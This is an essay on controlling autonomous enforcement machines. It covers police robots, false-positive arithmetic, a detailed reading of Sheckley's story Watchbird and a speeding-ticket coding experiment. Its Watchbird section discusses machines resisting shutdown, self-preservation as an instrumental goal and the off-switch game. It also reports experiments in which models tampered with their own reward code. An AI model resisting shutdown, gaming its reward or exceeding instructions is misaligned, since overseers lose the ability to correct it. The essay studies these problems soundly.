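# Controlling autonomous machines that enforce rules on people

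## What an enforcement agent does and where it can go wrong

An enforcement agent is a machine or program that detects when someone breaks a rule and itself acts on that person. A familiar example is a speed camera linked to a computer that sends out fines. Governments have also let software raise debts against people on welfare, companies have offered schools drones meant to stop a gunman, and armies are developing weapons that pick their own targets. These machines do work that used to be done by police officers, officials and soldiers. Controlling such a machine means ensuring that it acts only on the people its makers intended and that no one, including its owner, can use it for another purpose.

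Lawyers have discussed these systems as a class since at least 2012. *Confronting Automated Law Enforcement* (Blackman, 2012), a set of notes on a conference talk that year, records a working definition: the system takes input from unattended sensors, determines that someone has committed or will commit a crime, and responds, with some power to punish. This definition includes machines that act before a crime has happened. In a work of the same title, Hartzog (2013), one of the speakers, described a repeating loop of surveillance, analysis and enforcement, in which a government can automate one stage and leave the rest to people.

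### One act of enforcement

On 1 May 2026, the traffic police of Hangzhou, in eastern China, put 15 humanoid robots on duty around the West Lake, a tourist area (Popa, 2026, *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*). Suppose a pedestrian there crosses against the light.

1. Somebody has already written a rule: pedestrians wait for green.
2. Sensors observe. The robot's cameras film the crossing.
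3. Software classifies. Visual recognition sorts what the cameras filmed into "violation" or "no violation".
4. Someone or something decides what to do. In Hangzhou the robot sends a file to the police bureau's early warning centre, and a human there decides.
5. Someone or something applies the measure, such as a fine.
6. A review may follow, if the pedestrian objects and some body has the power to undo the measure.

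On their own, the Hangzhou robots can do little more to anyone than scold a jaywalker. Popa notes that Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers and not to equipment, which avoids the awkward question of what happens when a machine identifies the wrong person. Press accounts disagree on whether Chinese robots do more than this. Elliott wrote in February 2026, in *'Robocops' could patrol Britain's streets within three years, police experts say*, that they issue fines. Popa's account is later and traces where the file on a violation goes, so it is probably more reliable, at least for Hangzhou.

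A person is not technically necessary at step four. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) observed in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that, for some crimes, machines could already detect the offence, identify the offender and impose the punishment with no human involved.

### Remote-controlled and autonomous machines

With a remote-controlled machine, a human operator decides each use of force, meaning any physical action against a person, from pushing to killing. Once someone has switched on an autonomous machine, it selects the person and uses force without a further human decision.

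A machine can be autonomous in this sense without being intelligent. Blackman's notes list Ceballos, a 1974 California case about a trap gun, a weapon rigged to fire at whoever triggers it. After the owner has loaded it, nobody decides whether to fire or at whom.

*Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, treats a robot as any mechanical object that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts. It describes several degrees of independence that engineers distinguish. Under teleoperation, a person does all the steering. Under assisted teleoperation, the robot makes small corrections, such as avoiding an obstacle the operator is steering towards. Under supervisory control, the operator sends the robot to a location, watches its progress and can override it. Under executive control, the operator sets only a general goal, such as patrolling a site, and the robot works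 out the rest. One robot may operate at different degrees for different tasks.

That scale mostly describes movement, so it can be misleading about autonomy in enforcement. A patrol robot that navigates a car park by itself but only films is less autonomous as an enforcer than a fixed camera whose computer sends out fines.

Human control means that a named person has the information, time and authority to approve, change or stop what the machine does to someone. This is stricter than having a person nearby. A central dispute in the treaty talks on autonomous weapons is how much human control is enough.

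Most police robots in use today are remote-controlled. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has three tactical models, including a four-legged one that officers call Digidog. The NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), a policy updated on 4 February, requires a trained operator to stay at the scene and keep continuous control. The robots carry no weapons, and officers may not use them for routine patrol, traffic enforcement, crowd control or immobilising a suspect, so they are not, strictly speaking, enforcement agents.

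US Immigration and Customs Enforcement plans to spend up to $2 million on similar robot dogs. *ICE is planning to purchase robot dogs* (Attack of the Fanboy, 2026), which relays a report by ABC News, quotes the agency's procurement notice as describing a "remotely operated robotic capability". Police in Łódź, Poland, also have a remote-controlled robot, and they say it cannot replace officers' judgement, according to the Greek news item *Πολωνία* (enikos.gr). Garrick's *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT* describes an armoured vehicle that comes closer to using force because it can breach walls and release gas. An officer operates it from inside or at a distance.

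The exceptions are patrol robots that navigate alone, and they have not done well. In 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, Proof News reporters identified at least 21 deployments of security robots by businesses and public bodies since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Dublin, Ohio, withdrew its robot in May 2026 after less than ten months, during which it had led to no tickets or arrests. In Tempe, Arizona, a robot ordered a bystander off the premises, and a video of him outwitting it appeared on a television comedy show. These examples don't cover all police robots, but in every case where a machine does anything physical to a person, an officer is operating it.

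The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sees a fundamental difference between police robots controlled by a live operator and fully autonomous ones. Its warnings about armed police robots concern those with an operator. It calls the use of force by fully autonomous robots "an entirely separate issue", for which it says the United States is far from ready.

### The case for such machines

Speed is the best-documented advantage. Police in Chula Vista, California, launch drones from the roof of their headquarters to answer emergency calls. According to the department's records, which Isaacs and colleagues cite, a drone reaches the most serious calls in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 for officers on the ground. For less urgent calls, the averages are 6.2 and 10.5 minutes. In nearly a quarter of cases, the operator closed the call without sending anyone. The drones only observe and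 cannot arrest anyone or treat a wound. But what the operator sees can be enough to prevent a shooting. When a caller reported a man waving a gun, the drone operator saw that he was holding a lighter and told the officers before they arrived.

Bomb-disposal robots were originally introduced to keep officers out of danger. Keeping officers safe may also make them more restrained, because an officer who fears for their life may shoot too early. *Robocops to the Rescue?* (Hamilton and Shackelford, 2025) begins with a Chicago traffic stop in March 2024 in which police fired as many as 96 shots in 46 seconds and killed a man who had shot an officer in the forearm. The paper proposes using robots to reduce face-to-face encounters. A machine feels neither fear nor anger, and its operator, some distance away, can wait for a negotiator. The operator may also have time to try a less-lethal weapon,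 which is designed to incapacitate without killing but can still kill. An officer often cannot use an electric-shock device on an armed person because its range is too short.

Distance may make operators more careful, but this is unsettled. Isaacs and colleagues also raise the worry that people use force more readily on a figure on a screen, and they quote a military drone pilot who compared his job to a video game. They call for more study, which seems right. Hamilton and Shackelford claim more than the evidence supports when they credit robots with an "inherent technological objectivity". Software that predicts traffic violations from old police records will reflect where officers used to look, which may not be where drivers broke the law.

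Staff shortages give departments a more practical motive. In *Humanoids in uniform*, Singh, a police lieutenant, cites a national survey in which 65% of American agencies had cut services or closed specialised units because they had too few officers. He suggests that humanoid robots could take minor reports and issue traffic citations. Elliott quotes the criminologist Ivan Sun, who expects robots to chase a robber for five miles without tiring and to spot a weapon from 100 metres. Nobody has shown a police robot doing either.

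Supporters can also point out that a machine that senses and classifies can log what its cameras captured, which rule it applied and when, and that a court could check this log against an officer's memory. But the owner decides what the machine records and keeps. The NYPD states that it does not record or retain any video, sound or sensor data from its tactical robots, even though the robots may be able to record. This protects the privacy of people in the robots' view, but it also means that no footage exists if someone later complains.

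### Necessity and proportionality

Any machine that uses force on behalf of the police does a job that already has rules. The most widely cited are the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990). They require force to be necessary, so officers must try non-violent means first and use force only if other means remain ineffective or offer no promise of success. Force must also be proportionate to the seriousness of the offence and the legitimate aim. Officers may use firearms only against grave dangers, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and may kill intentionally only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life. They must normally identify themselves and give a warning, with time for the person to heed it. Afterwards they must report any injury or death, and the people affected must have access to an independent process, including a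 judicial one.

A UN Crime Congress adopted the principles in Havana, and as such they do not bind member states. Their key norms carry more weight than that suggests, since according to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* many lawyers and courts regard them as binding international law. (American courts ask instead whether force was "reasonable" under the Fourth Amendment.)

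Machines fit these rules badly where necessity is concerned, because judging whether talking, waiting or retreating might still work is hard to write as a threshold in software. They fit better on self-defence, which is no reason to shoot if only a robot is at risk. Isaacs and colleagues point out that existing police policies assume an officer who is at the scene and may be afraid. A department that took the rules seriously would have to hold a remote operator to a stricter standard than an officer in the street.

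### Routes to harm

An enforcement agent can harm people in at least six ways, and they arise at different steps.

- The rule may be wrong. Isaacs and colleagues point out that legislators did not foresee perfect enforcement, meaning enforcement that catches or prevents nearly every breach, so a machine that fined every jaywalker would apply the law in a way its authors never considered. The general name for a gap between the rule a machine has and what its makers wanted is misspecification.
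- The machine may produce a false positive, wrongly identifying someone as a rule-breaker or a threat. An error by a licence-plate reader led Californian police to stop a civil-rights lawyer, in a case that The Nation's *Defund the Police Algorithms* recounts.
- The principal, meaning the person or body whose instructions the machine carries out, may abuse it. A police chief with plate-reading patrol robots could find out who visits a clinic, a place of worship or a support group.
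- An outsider may take it over. Someone who broke into the control link of an armed robot could aim it, a danger that the Policing Project's *Force* lists among the objections to arming robots at all.
- Its use may expand to people or offences for which nobody approved it. In 2016 police in Dallas attached explosives to a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot and killed a gunman with it.
- It may remove the human officer who could refuse an order. An officer told to fire on a peaceful crowd can say no, and a machine will fire unless someone has designed it not to.

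Enforcement machines can also cause ordinary accidents. In 2016 a patrol robot at a Californian shopping centre ran over a toddler's foot, according to 404 Media. To prevent such accidents, these machines need the same safety engineering as any other moving machine.

Refusal is easy to overlook because it rarely appears in a specification. Under the UN principles, no government may punish an officer for refusing an order to use force when the refusal complies with the principles. Officers also cannot plead obedience if an order to use force resulted in death or serious injury, they knew the order was manifestly unlawful, and they had a reasonable chance to refuse it. Both provisions assume that a person carries out the order. Remote control still requires people to do this, but perhaps not many. Isaacs and colleagues report predictions that one officer could supervise dozens of robots. If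 so, a commander would need far fewer people to cooperate with an unlawful order.

### Why a good detector still flags mostly innocent people

False positives deserve a calculation, because intuition handles them badly. Suppose that a city scans a million people and that ten of them carry a weapon. The detector finds 99% of weapons and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. (The figures are made up, but they show how the arithmetic works.)

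- Correct alarms: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- False alarms: 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.0098

The detector flags about 1,000 innocent people, and only about one alarm in a hundred is real. It wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand, but innocent people outnumber armed ones by about 100,000 to one.

Finding more of the weapons barely raises the share of alarms that are real, because a detector that caught all ten would still raise 1,000 false alarms. To make half the alarms real, the engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%. Scanning only people who are more likely to carry weapons would also raise the share. If one person in a hundred carried a weapon, the original detector would raise 9,900 correct alarms and 990 false ones per million people, so roughly ten alarms in eleven would be real.

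A second check helps much more if its mistakes are independent of the first. Another detector of the same quality, applied only to the people the first one flagged, would then leave about one false alarm and nearly ten correct ones. But independence is hard to achieve, because an umbrella that looks like a rifle on one camera may well look like one on the next. A person who examines the image, or walks over and asks, is more likely to catch this kind of mistake than a second copy of the same software.

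The harm from the 1,000 false alarms depends on steps four and five. If an officer who knows that most alarms are false responds to each one with a question, the result is a thousand short, annoying conversations. An autonomous machine that responded to each alarm with an electric shock would injure about a thousand innocent people to stop ten armed ones, and this would happen every day if the city scanned everyone daily.

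## Watchbird, a 1953 story about machines built to prevent murder

In *Watchbird*, Sheckley (1953) imagined a flying machine that detects people about to commit murder and stops them with an electric shock. The American magazine Galaxy Science Fiction printed the story that February, and a radio version followed. Tangent Online's *Watchbird* calls it a "quintessential example" of cautionary science fiction. The story is unusually useful for thinking about enforcement agents because an engineer recites the machine's instructions, so readers can check whether each disaster follows from them.

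### The specification

In the story, criminologists discover that people about to kill give off unusual brain waves and glandular secretions. Their first detector is too big to move. Police stations get smaller ones, but officers can't reach the scene in time, so engineers combine the detector and a weapon in a flying machine that acts alone, the watchbird. The US government orders watchbirds for every city and town and divides the country among seven manufacturers.

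Gelsen, one of the seven, objects to the circuits that let the machines learn. A government representative reminds him of his own testimony that, without these circuits, the watchbirds would stop only an estimated 70% of murders, because some killers show none of the signs. This is a good reply, since in a country with 10,000 attempted murders a year, the other 30% would mean 3,000 deaths. Gelsen's only counterargument is a feeling that machines shouldn't make such decisions.

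His chief engineer, Macintyre, later explains the five conditions that every watchbird contains:

1. The machine's purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is an act of violence in which one living organism does the "breaking, mangling, maltreating or otherwise stopping the functions" of another.
3. Most murderers show certain chemical and electrical changes, which the machine can detect.
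4. Some living organisms commit murder without showing these changes.
5. The machine can detect those organisms from data that fit the definition in condition two.

Readers later learn that each watchbird is also instructed to return to its factory once a week for a check and is allowed to kill a murderer if all other means fail.

Macintyre considers this foolproof, but condition two doesn't mention human beings, intent or the law. A butcher satisfies it, as does a surgeon making an incision.

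Condition three kept the early machines away from butchers. A man who slaughters pigs for a living presumably doesn't have a murderer's brain waves as he works, so the detector did not respond to him and the bad definition did no harm. Conditions four and five removed this protection because they let the machines act on anything that fitted the definition. The fix for the missing 30% therefore exposed a mistake that had been in the specification from the start. Tests on machines without learning circuits would not have found it.

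This is misspecification. Researchers use several overlapping terms for it and closely related problems, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists outer misalignment, specification gaming, reward hacking and "goodharting" among them. These terms have different technical meanings but describe a similar failure.

### How the definition spread

At first the machines do what their makers hoped. One stuns a thief who is about to shoot a grocer. Another finds a hired killer who feels nothing about his work and shows none of the signs. He keeps trying to aim, and the third shock kills him. Violent crime falls by half, then by half again.

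Then a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker. Another gets into a prison during an execution and strikes down the warden and guards. Others stop a farmer from whipping his horse, a hunter from shooting a deer, and fishermen from fishing, including one whose family is starving. An old man who tries to swat a fly gets a mild shock that stops his weak heart. When a surgeon begins to cut, a watchbird drives him away, and the patient dies while the machine stands guard. A driver who pulls over for a nap can't turn off his engine, because the machines now treat cars as alive. Eventually they treat the Earth as a living organism too, and stop farmers from ploughing it.

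The butcher, the deer hunter and the old man with the newspaper all fit condition two as Macintyre states it. So does the farmer with the whip, since the definition includes maltreating. The machines only discovered that their instructions already covered these cases. But none of the five conditions explains what a living organism is, so the machines worked that out from what they had observed and wrongly included the car and the Earth.

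Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has separate names for these failures. Specification gaming occurs when the specification is flawed. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns an unintended goal that was consistent with its training but produces bad results in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in several deep-learning systems that this can happen even with a correct specification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that earned a reward in a game only for collecting a coin. During training, reaching the end of the level usually meant getting the coin, so the agent learned to head for the end. The same paper notes that a faulty specification and faulty generalization can occur together, as they do in the watchbirds.

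In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, explains why learners go wrong like this. Any set of examples fits an enormous number of concepts. The one a machine learns depends on how it generalises, and may not be the one people had in mind. He retells a story, possibly untrue, about software that was trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs and then failed the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the software had learned to recognise clouds.

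More examples may not help if the new case raises a question that none of the old ones did. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American whose life support was disputed in court for years. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether ending her life support was murder, since nobody in ancient Greece was on life support.

Each watchbird also transmits its new definitions to all the others, and nobody monitors what they send. A mistake about one butcher therefore becomes the rule for thousands of machines almost at once. If a police officer arrested a butcher for murder, only that officer would be making the mistake, and a sergeant would correct it. If each new definition had needed a person's approval before the network passed it on, the watchbirds' mistake would probably not have spread beyond the slaughterhouse.

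Macintyre proposes a "restricting circuit" that would tell the machines which things look like murder but aren't. Gelsen doubts that anyone could write it without first knowing exactly what murder is. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* makes the similar point that each exception rules out one bad result but leaves countless others. His example is an imaginary device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. When the user asks it to get his mother as far as possible from the centre of a burning building, it blows the building up. When he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

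That argument is less damaging to Macintyre than it first seems. A single amendment, replacing "living organism" with "human being", would have saved the butcher, the fisherman, the old man and the driver. But to handle the execution, the surgery or a killing in self-defence, the engineers would have needed something like the law of homicide, which courts are still working out. The exceptions may never be complete, but a few would have prevented most of the deaths in the story.

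### Why the machines began to kill

The watchbirds may kill only if all other means have failed, which they judge by how the number of murders has changed since they began work. By the time they make this judgment, their definition of murder includes fishing and harvesting, so the number has risen enormously.

As an invented example, suppose people in a city attempt 100 murders a month, and the watchbirds reduce this to 25. If the machines then start counting 10,000 killings of animals as well, their monthly total is 10,025. Attempts to murder people have fallen by three quarters, but the machines' count has risen about a hundredfold. Judged by that count, mild shocks don't work, so the watchbirds start giving lethal ones.

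Actual homicide also rises. Late in the story, a police captain reports a 50% increase, because the watchbirds are too busy with cars and spiders to protect people.

Humans also shift their standards without noticing. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people recognise cancerous cells, notes that people typically become more reluctant to report a target when it is rare, but that Levari and colleagues found people began to apply a category more liberally. Which effect appears can depend on whether people learn after each judgement if they were right, and the watchbirds never learn this. Concepts of harm can also widen across a whole society. According to *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, "bullying" once referred to intentional, repeated aggression among children and now extends to adults at work and to milder acts.

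The watchbirds' designers could have prevented the escalation without improving the definition. The same machines defined the offence, counted the offences and used the count to decide how much force was justified. If someone else, such as the skeleton staff of the police homicide squad, had kept the count using a fixed definition, the figures would have shown early on that mild shocks were working.

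### Why nobody could switch them off

Washington orders a temporary shutdown soon after fishermen start complaining. But the watchbirds have no central control, so engineers have to turn each one off by hand when it comes in for its weekly check. A rival manufacturer, Monroe, turns off about a quarter of its machines this way.

The remaining watchbirds register what is happening at Monroe. Nobody has told them otherwise, so they classify themselves as living organisms and treat switching one off as murder. When Gelsen's senior control engineer next tries to switch one off, a watchbird knocks him unconscious. The machines then stop returning for checks, because preserving life, including their own, outranks the order to return. Without repairs they would wear out in six months to a year, but the country would starve before then because farmers can't harvest.

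Some of the problem is ordinary bad engineering. A radio signal that disabled every watchbird at once would have worked on the day of the shutdown order, but a gradual shutdown let the machines that were still flying learn from it.

Alignment researchers usually explain resistance to shutdown differently. A machine sent to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch becomes a necessary step in the task. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) argues that this applies to almost any definite objective. Self-preservation is then an instrumental goal, one that a machine pursues because it helps with another goal. Gelsen protests that his machines have no sense of self-preservation, but on this account a machine can resist shutdown without one.

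In Sheckley's story, the watchbirds resist being switched off because they count themselves among the living things they are meant to protect. Telling them that machines aren't alive would remove that reason, but a sufficiently capable watchbird could still resist for a different one, having worked out that it can't prevent murders while switched off.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes that the instrumental argument supports the prediction that AI systems will take power from humanity altogether. He separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it whatever the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he doesn't rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. This is a serious objection to the prediction about humanity, but it gives little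 reassurance about a watchbird, which has one purpose and nothing to weigh against it.

### The off-switch game

A machine can have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed this with a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot aims to do what is best for a particular human, but it isn't sure whether an action it is considering would help or harm her. It can bypass the switch and act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

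Suppose the action brings a benefit of 10 with probability 0.8 and a loss of 20 with probability 0.2. The human knows which outcome would occur and blocks the action only if it would bring the loss.

| The robot's choice | Action is good (0.8) | Action is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 8 + 0 = 8 |

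Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the human prevents an expected loss of 4 (0.2 × 20). In general, waiting improves on the robot's next-best option by the smaller of two amounts, the expected benefit from the good cases (8 here) and the expected loss from the bad ones (4). If the human judges perfectly, waiting is better whenever the robot believes that both cases are possible, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

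Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth 10. Deferring to a perfect human is also worth 10, so the robot gains nothing by it. If the human ever makes a mistake, deferring is worse than acting. For example, deferring to someone who wrongly blocks one good action in twenty is worth 9.5.

An uncertain robot can tolerate a much less reliable human. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in both cases, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, which is more than 4 as long as she is wrong less than a third of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that if the human is imperfectly rational, the robot must be uncertain, or it will disable the switch.

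The watchbirds are wrongly certain that swatting a fly or catching a fish is murder, so they treat an engineer who reaches for the off switch as another murderer. For a machine unsure of its definition of murder, the attempt to shut it down would have been strong evidence that these acts weren't murder.

A robot that is too unsure of what people want can't choose useful actions, though, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as the robot has more actions to choose from. They also concede that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the result weakens if the robot is overconfident or if people's interventions are a poor guide to what is good for them.

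The same paper describes an alternative by Thornley that doesn't depend on uncertainty about goals. He proposes an agent with no preference between running for a longer time and a shorter one. A watchbird of this kind would have no reason to avoid the repair shop unless it also counted its own shutdown as a murder.

### Who should hold the switch

In the off-switch game, the robot serves the person who holds the switch. An enforcement agent serves the public by acting against someone, and that person can't hold the switch because, like the thief in the grocer's shop, they would press it every time.

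Deferring to a person with an off switch makes sense only if that person tends to let good actions through and stop bad ones. Someone who presses the switch at random gives the machine no useful information. A murderer is worse, because he most wants to stop the machine when it is about to save a life. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine whose beliefs follow a normal distribution can't gain by deferring if the human is, on average, more likely to block better actions. Their example of someone unsuited to hold the switch is a toddler alone in a self-driving car.

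The switch therefore has to go to a third party, such as a police supervisor, who needs enough time and information to use it. In the game, asking has no downside, but a murder can take seconds. In the example above, suppose the machine arrives too late half the time because it waits for the supervisor. The benefit from the good cases falls from 8 to 4, so waiting is no better than acting at once.

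The supervisor may also know less than the machine. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied cases where neither side sees everything. In one example, an AI assistant has code that would delete files. Only the assistant knows which version of the operating system the code suits, and only the human knows which version she has. If the assistant always asks her before running the code, the result is worth 1 on average. If it asks only about code for the newer version, and runs code for the older version without asking because that code does little damage if it fails, the result is worth 1.75. The best policy for both of them therefore has the assistant sometimes act without permission, even though the human is perfectly rational.

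Garber and colleagues also prove that a machine never needs to defer to someone who has no information the machine lacks. A supervisor who sees only the machine's video is close to that position, and is useful mainly because they understand the rule's purpose. In some cases, giving the supervisor better information makes the machine defer less.

Real supervisors are also less alert than the human in the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct mistakes when this took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. A supervisor who approves nearly everything gives the machine almost no information, so there is little point in having it wait for approval.

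Innocent people lose the most from this arrangement. Sheckley's surgeon knows better than anyone that the watchbird has made a mistake, but all he can do is tell someone to telephone the company. The watchbird has failed to distinguish him from a thief, so if it has to ignore the thief's protests, it will ignore his too. Designers could let a protest summon the supervisor without stopping the machine. That would help a man whom a watchbird had pinned to the ground, but it would be too late for the patient on the operating table.

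### Machines to hunt the machines

With the country close to famine, the manufacturers propose Hawks, faster and better-armoured machines that would hunt the watchbirds. Gelsen wants to let the watchbirds run down by themselves. The government representative calls this ridiculous and warns that refusing to cooperate will be treason.

The Hawks destroy 72 watchbirds one day but only 50 the next, because the surviving watchbirds learn from each loss and take cover. Macintyre is still confident because the Hawks learn faster. The Hawks have no restricting circuits, and the planners rejected remote control as too slow. Gelsen asks what the Hawks will hunt when the watchbirds are gone. In the last lines, a Hawk discovers that there are other kinds of living organism to kill.

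The planners had a sensible reason for each of these choices. A machine that hunts watchbirds has to be at least as fast and adaptable as they are, and an operator would slow it down. But speed, learning and independence also made the watchbirds impossible to stop. Anything that hunted the Hawks would have to be even faster, more adaptable and more independent, so each new layer of protection would be more dangerous than the last.

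The story is a good argument against policing machines with other machines that have to overpower them, but not against every way of using machines to police machines. The Hawks' target, like the watchbirds', was a category they could widen as they learned. A Hawk that could only follow the watchbird network's signals, and that stopped working after a month, would have been a worse hunter but much safer. A filter inside the watchbird that could only block its actions would have needed no weapon.

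### Would a modern system make this mistake?

Sheckley's machines fail because they don't interpret "murder" the way people do. Today's language models interpret the word correctly, at least in ordinary cases. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sound moral reasons. Matthew Barnett made a related argument in 2023 in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, pointing out that GPT-4 generally follows the intention behind an instruction and that people can simply ask it whether an outcome is good or bad.

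This objection largely holds for the events of the story. A watchbird that consulted a current language model would not attack an old man over a fly.

The usual reply is that a machine can understand a rule without following it. Barnett attributes this view to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Yudkowsky, who hold that the hard part was always getting a machine to care about human values. In a May 2024 preface to his essay on wishes, Yudkowsky insists that the essay was about what a machine would have to want, not what it could understand. Barnett answers that these researchers also expected specifying human values in a usable form to be hard, and that they should admit this has turned out easier. He seems right about that, but it doesn't make getting a machine to care about those values any easier.

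Thorstad's test can't settle the question, because it only shows what a model says it would do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* provides some evidence of what models actually do. It describes an experiment in which researchers trained models in settings that rewarded minor cheating, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. Occasionally the models went on to tamper with their own code to change how it calculated their reward. Other AI agents have gone beyond explicit instructions while working.

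An enforcement agent may also have no language model in it. A camera that sounds an alarm when it detects the outline of a rifle has no concept of murder, and a machine that must react within a second may not have time to consult a model that does. And people don't always agree on what murder means. Opponents of the death penalty sometimes call an execution murder, but it isn't murder under the law of a state that carries it out. Even if a model understands both uses of the word, someone still has to decide which one the machine will enforce.

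The story is limited evidence. Anyone can read condition two and see that it covers butchers, so the story can show that certain instructions have certain consequences, but not how likely such a failure is. Sheckley gave the machines no central switch, had nobody check their shared definitions, and released them across the whole country almost at once. Changing any of these choices might have ended the story early. He also assumed that a flying machine could detect an intention to kill.

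Nate Soares, another researcher at the institute, has called the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia* "pretty realistic". He meant that it keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods because its objective leaves out most of what its author cares about. Sheckley's story is realistic in the same way. *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley*, a short review on a University of Sydney blog, blames the catastrophe on learning combined with literal-mindedness. This describes the machines accurately but omits the part people played. When Gelsen hears about the slaughterhouse worker, he correctly guesses that the watchbirds now count killing animals as murder, but he tells the meat packers to mechanise and goes back to his paperwork.

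## Rules turned into code: speeding tickets and Australian welfare debts

A speed limit is a number, so it seems easier to turn into code than murder, which Sheckley's engineers failed to define correctly. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a study presented in 2013 by four American academics, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti, tested whether programmers could write code that issued the right speeding tickets. It later became a chapter of the collection *Robot Law*. In 2015 the Australian government began using software to claim money back from people on welfare. That scheme, which Australians call Robodebt, shows the effect a coding choice can have when a government applies it to hundreds of thousands of people.

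### Fifty-two programs for one drive

The researchers recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and compiled a second dataset of speed limits. Fifty-two programmers, working separately, each wrote a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks to write the programs.

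Speeding was an easy offence to code because the programs only had to compare a car's speed with the limit. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability*, a commentary on an Oxford University blog, points out that speeding is a strict liability offence, so a driver is guilty whether or not they knew how fast they were going.

The researchers divided the programmers into three groups. They told the first group to implement "the letter of the law". They gave the second a written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy, and the third the same specification with a spoken briefing on it.

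The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Some students, especially in the letter-of-the-law group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. The totals varied partly because programmers, as Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports, had to choose between punishing every violation and following the law's intent, which they took to mean tolerating minor ones.

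Afterwards the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who said yes if she could secretly exempt herself. She may have been joking, but a programmer working on a real system could do this, and a ticketed driver would have no way of knowing that someone else was exempt.

### How one minute of speeding becomes sixty tickets

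Suppose the limit is 50 mph and a driver does 53 for exactly one minute. A sensor records the speed once a second, so the program receives 60 readings above the limit. The table shows the result of applying three reasonable-looking rules to these readings, and how it changes if the driver slows to 50 for one reading halfway through, or if the car's sensor records more often.

| The programmer's rule | Steady 53 mph | Slows to 50 for one reading | Ten readings a second |
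|---|---|---|---|
| One ticket for each reading above the limit | 60 | 59 | 600 |
| One ticket for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The same, but ignoring anything up to 5 mph over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each ticket costs $100, the same minute of driving costs $6,000, $100 or nothing, depending on the rule. Under the first rule, buying a better sensor multiplies the fine by ten. Under the second, a driver who briefly slows down pays twice as much as one who speeds the whole time. A programmer could fix that by merging stretches that are close together, but would then have to decide how close they must be.

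The speed limit doesn't settle any of this. Legislators didn't need to specify whether a minute of speeding is one offence or sixty, because an officer with a speed gun takes one reading, stops the car and writes one ticket. The students also had to decide whether a longer stretch of speeding was a more serious offence. No interpretation of the law could fix another problem in the recorded drive. On hilly roads the car exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it, so a program with no tolerance would have fined a driver who was trying to obey.

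Officers deal with such problems by using discretion, the freedom to decide whether and how to apply a rule in a particular case. Most of them allow 5 to 10 mph over the limit before they consider a ticket, according to Ars Technica. In an automated system, the programmer makes that decision once, in advance, for every driver, and perhaps without noticing. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022), a paper on turning legal rules into software, argues that code is always more specific and less flexible than the law it implements, so developers end up embedding their own interpretation.

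The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the programmers were students with no legal training, and a real traffic authority would tell them what counted as one offence. The researchers themselves recommended a software specification and rigorous testing. But programmers would need this guidance because the speed limit alone isn't enough to write the program from, and the authority could provide it only if it knew which questions to answer. According to Harry Surden, who moderated the conference session, commercial tax software already contains many judgements of this kind, which the US tax authority accepts more or less without question.

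### The case for consistent rules

Human discretion isn't obviously better. Economists who have studied speeding tickets find signs that officers often write down a lower speed than they measured, as a favour to the driver. Researchers dispute whether some groups of drivers get this favour more often, and the findings differ between police departments. Leniency also harms people, since by standard estimates speeding causes at least a third of fatal crashes in the United States.

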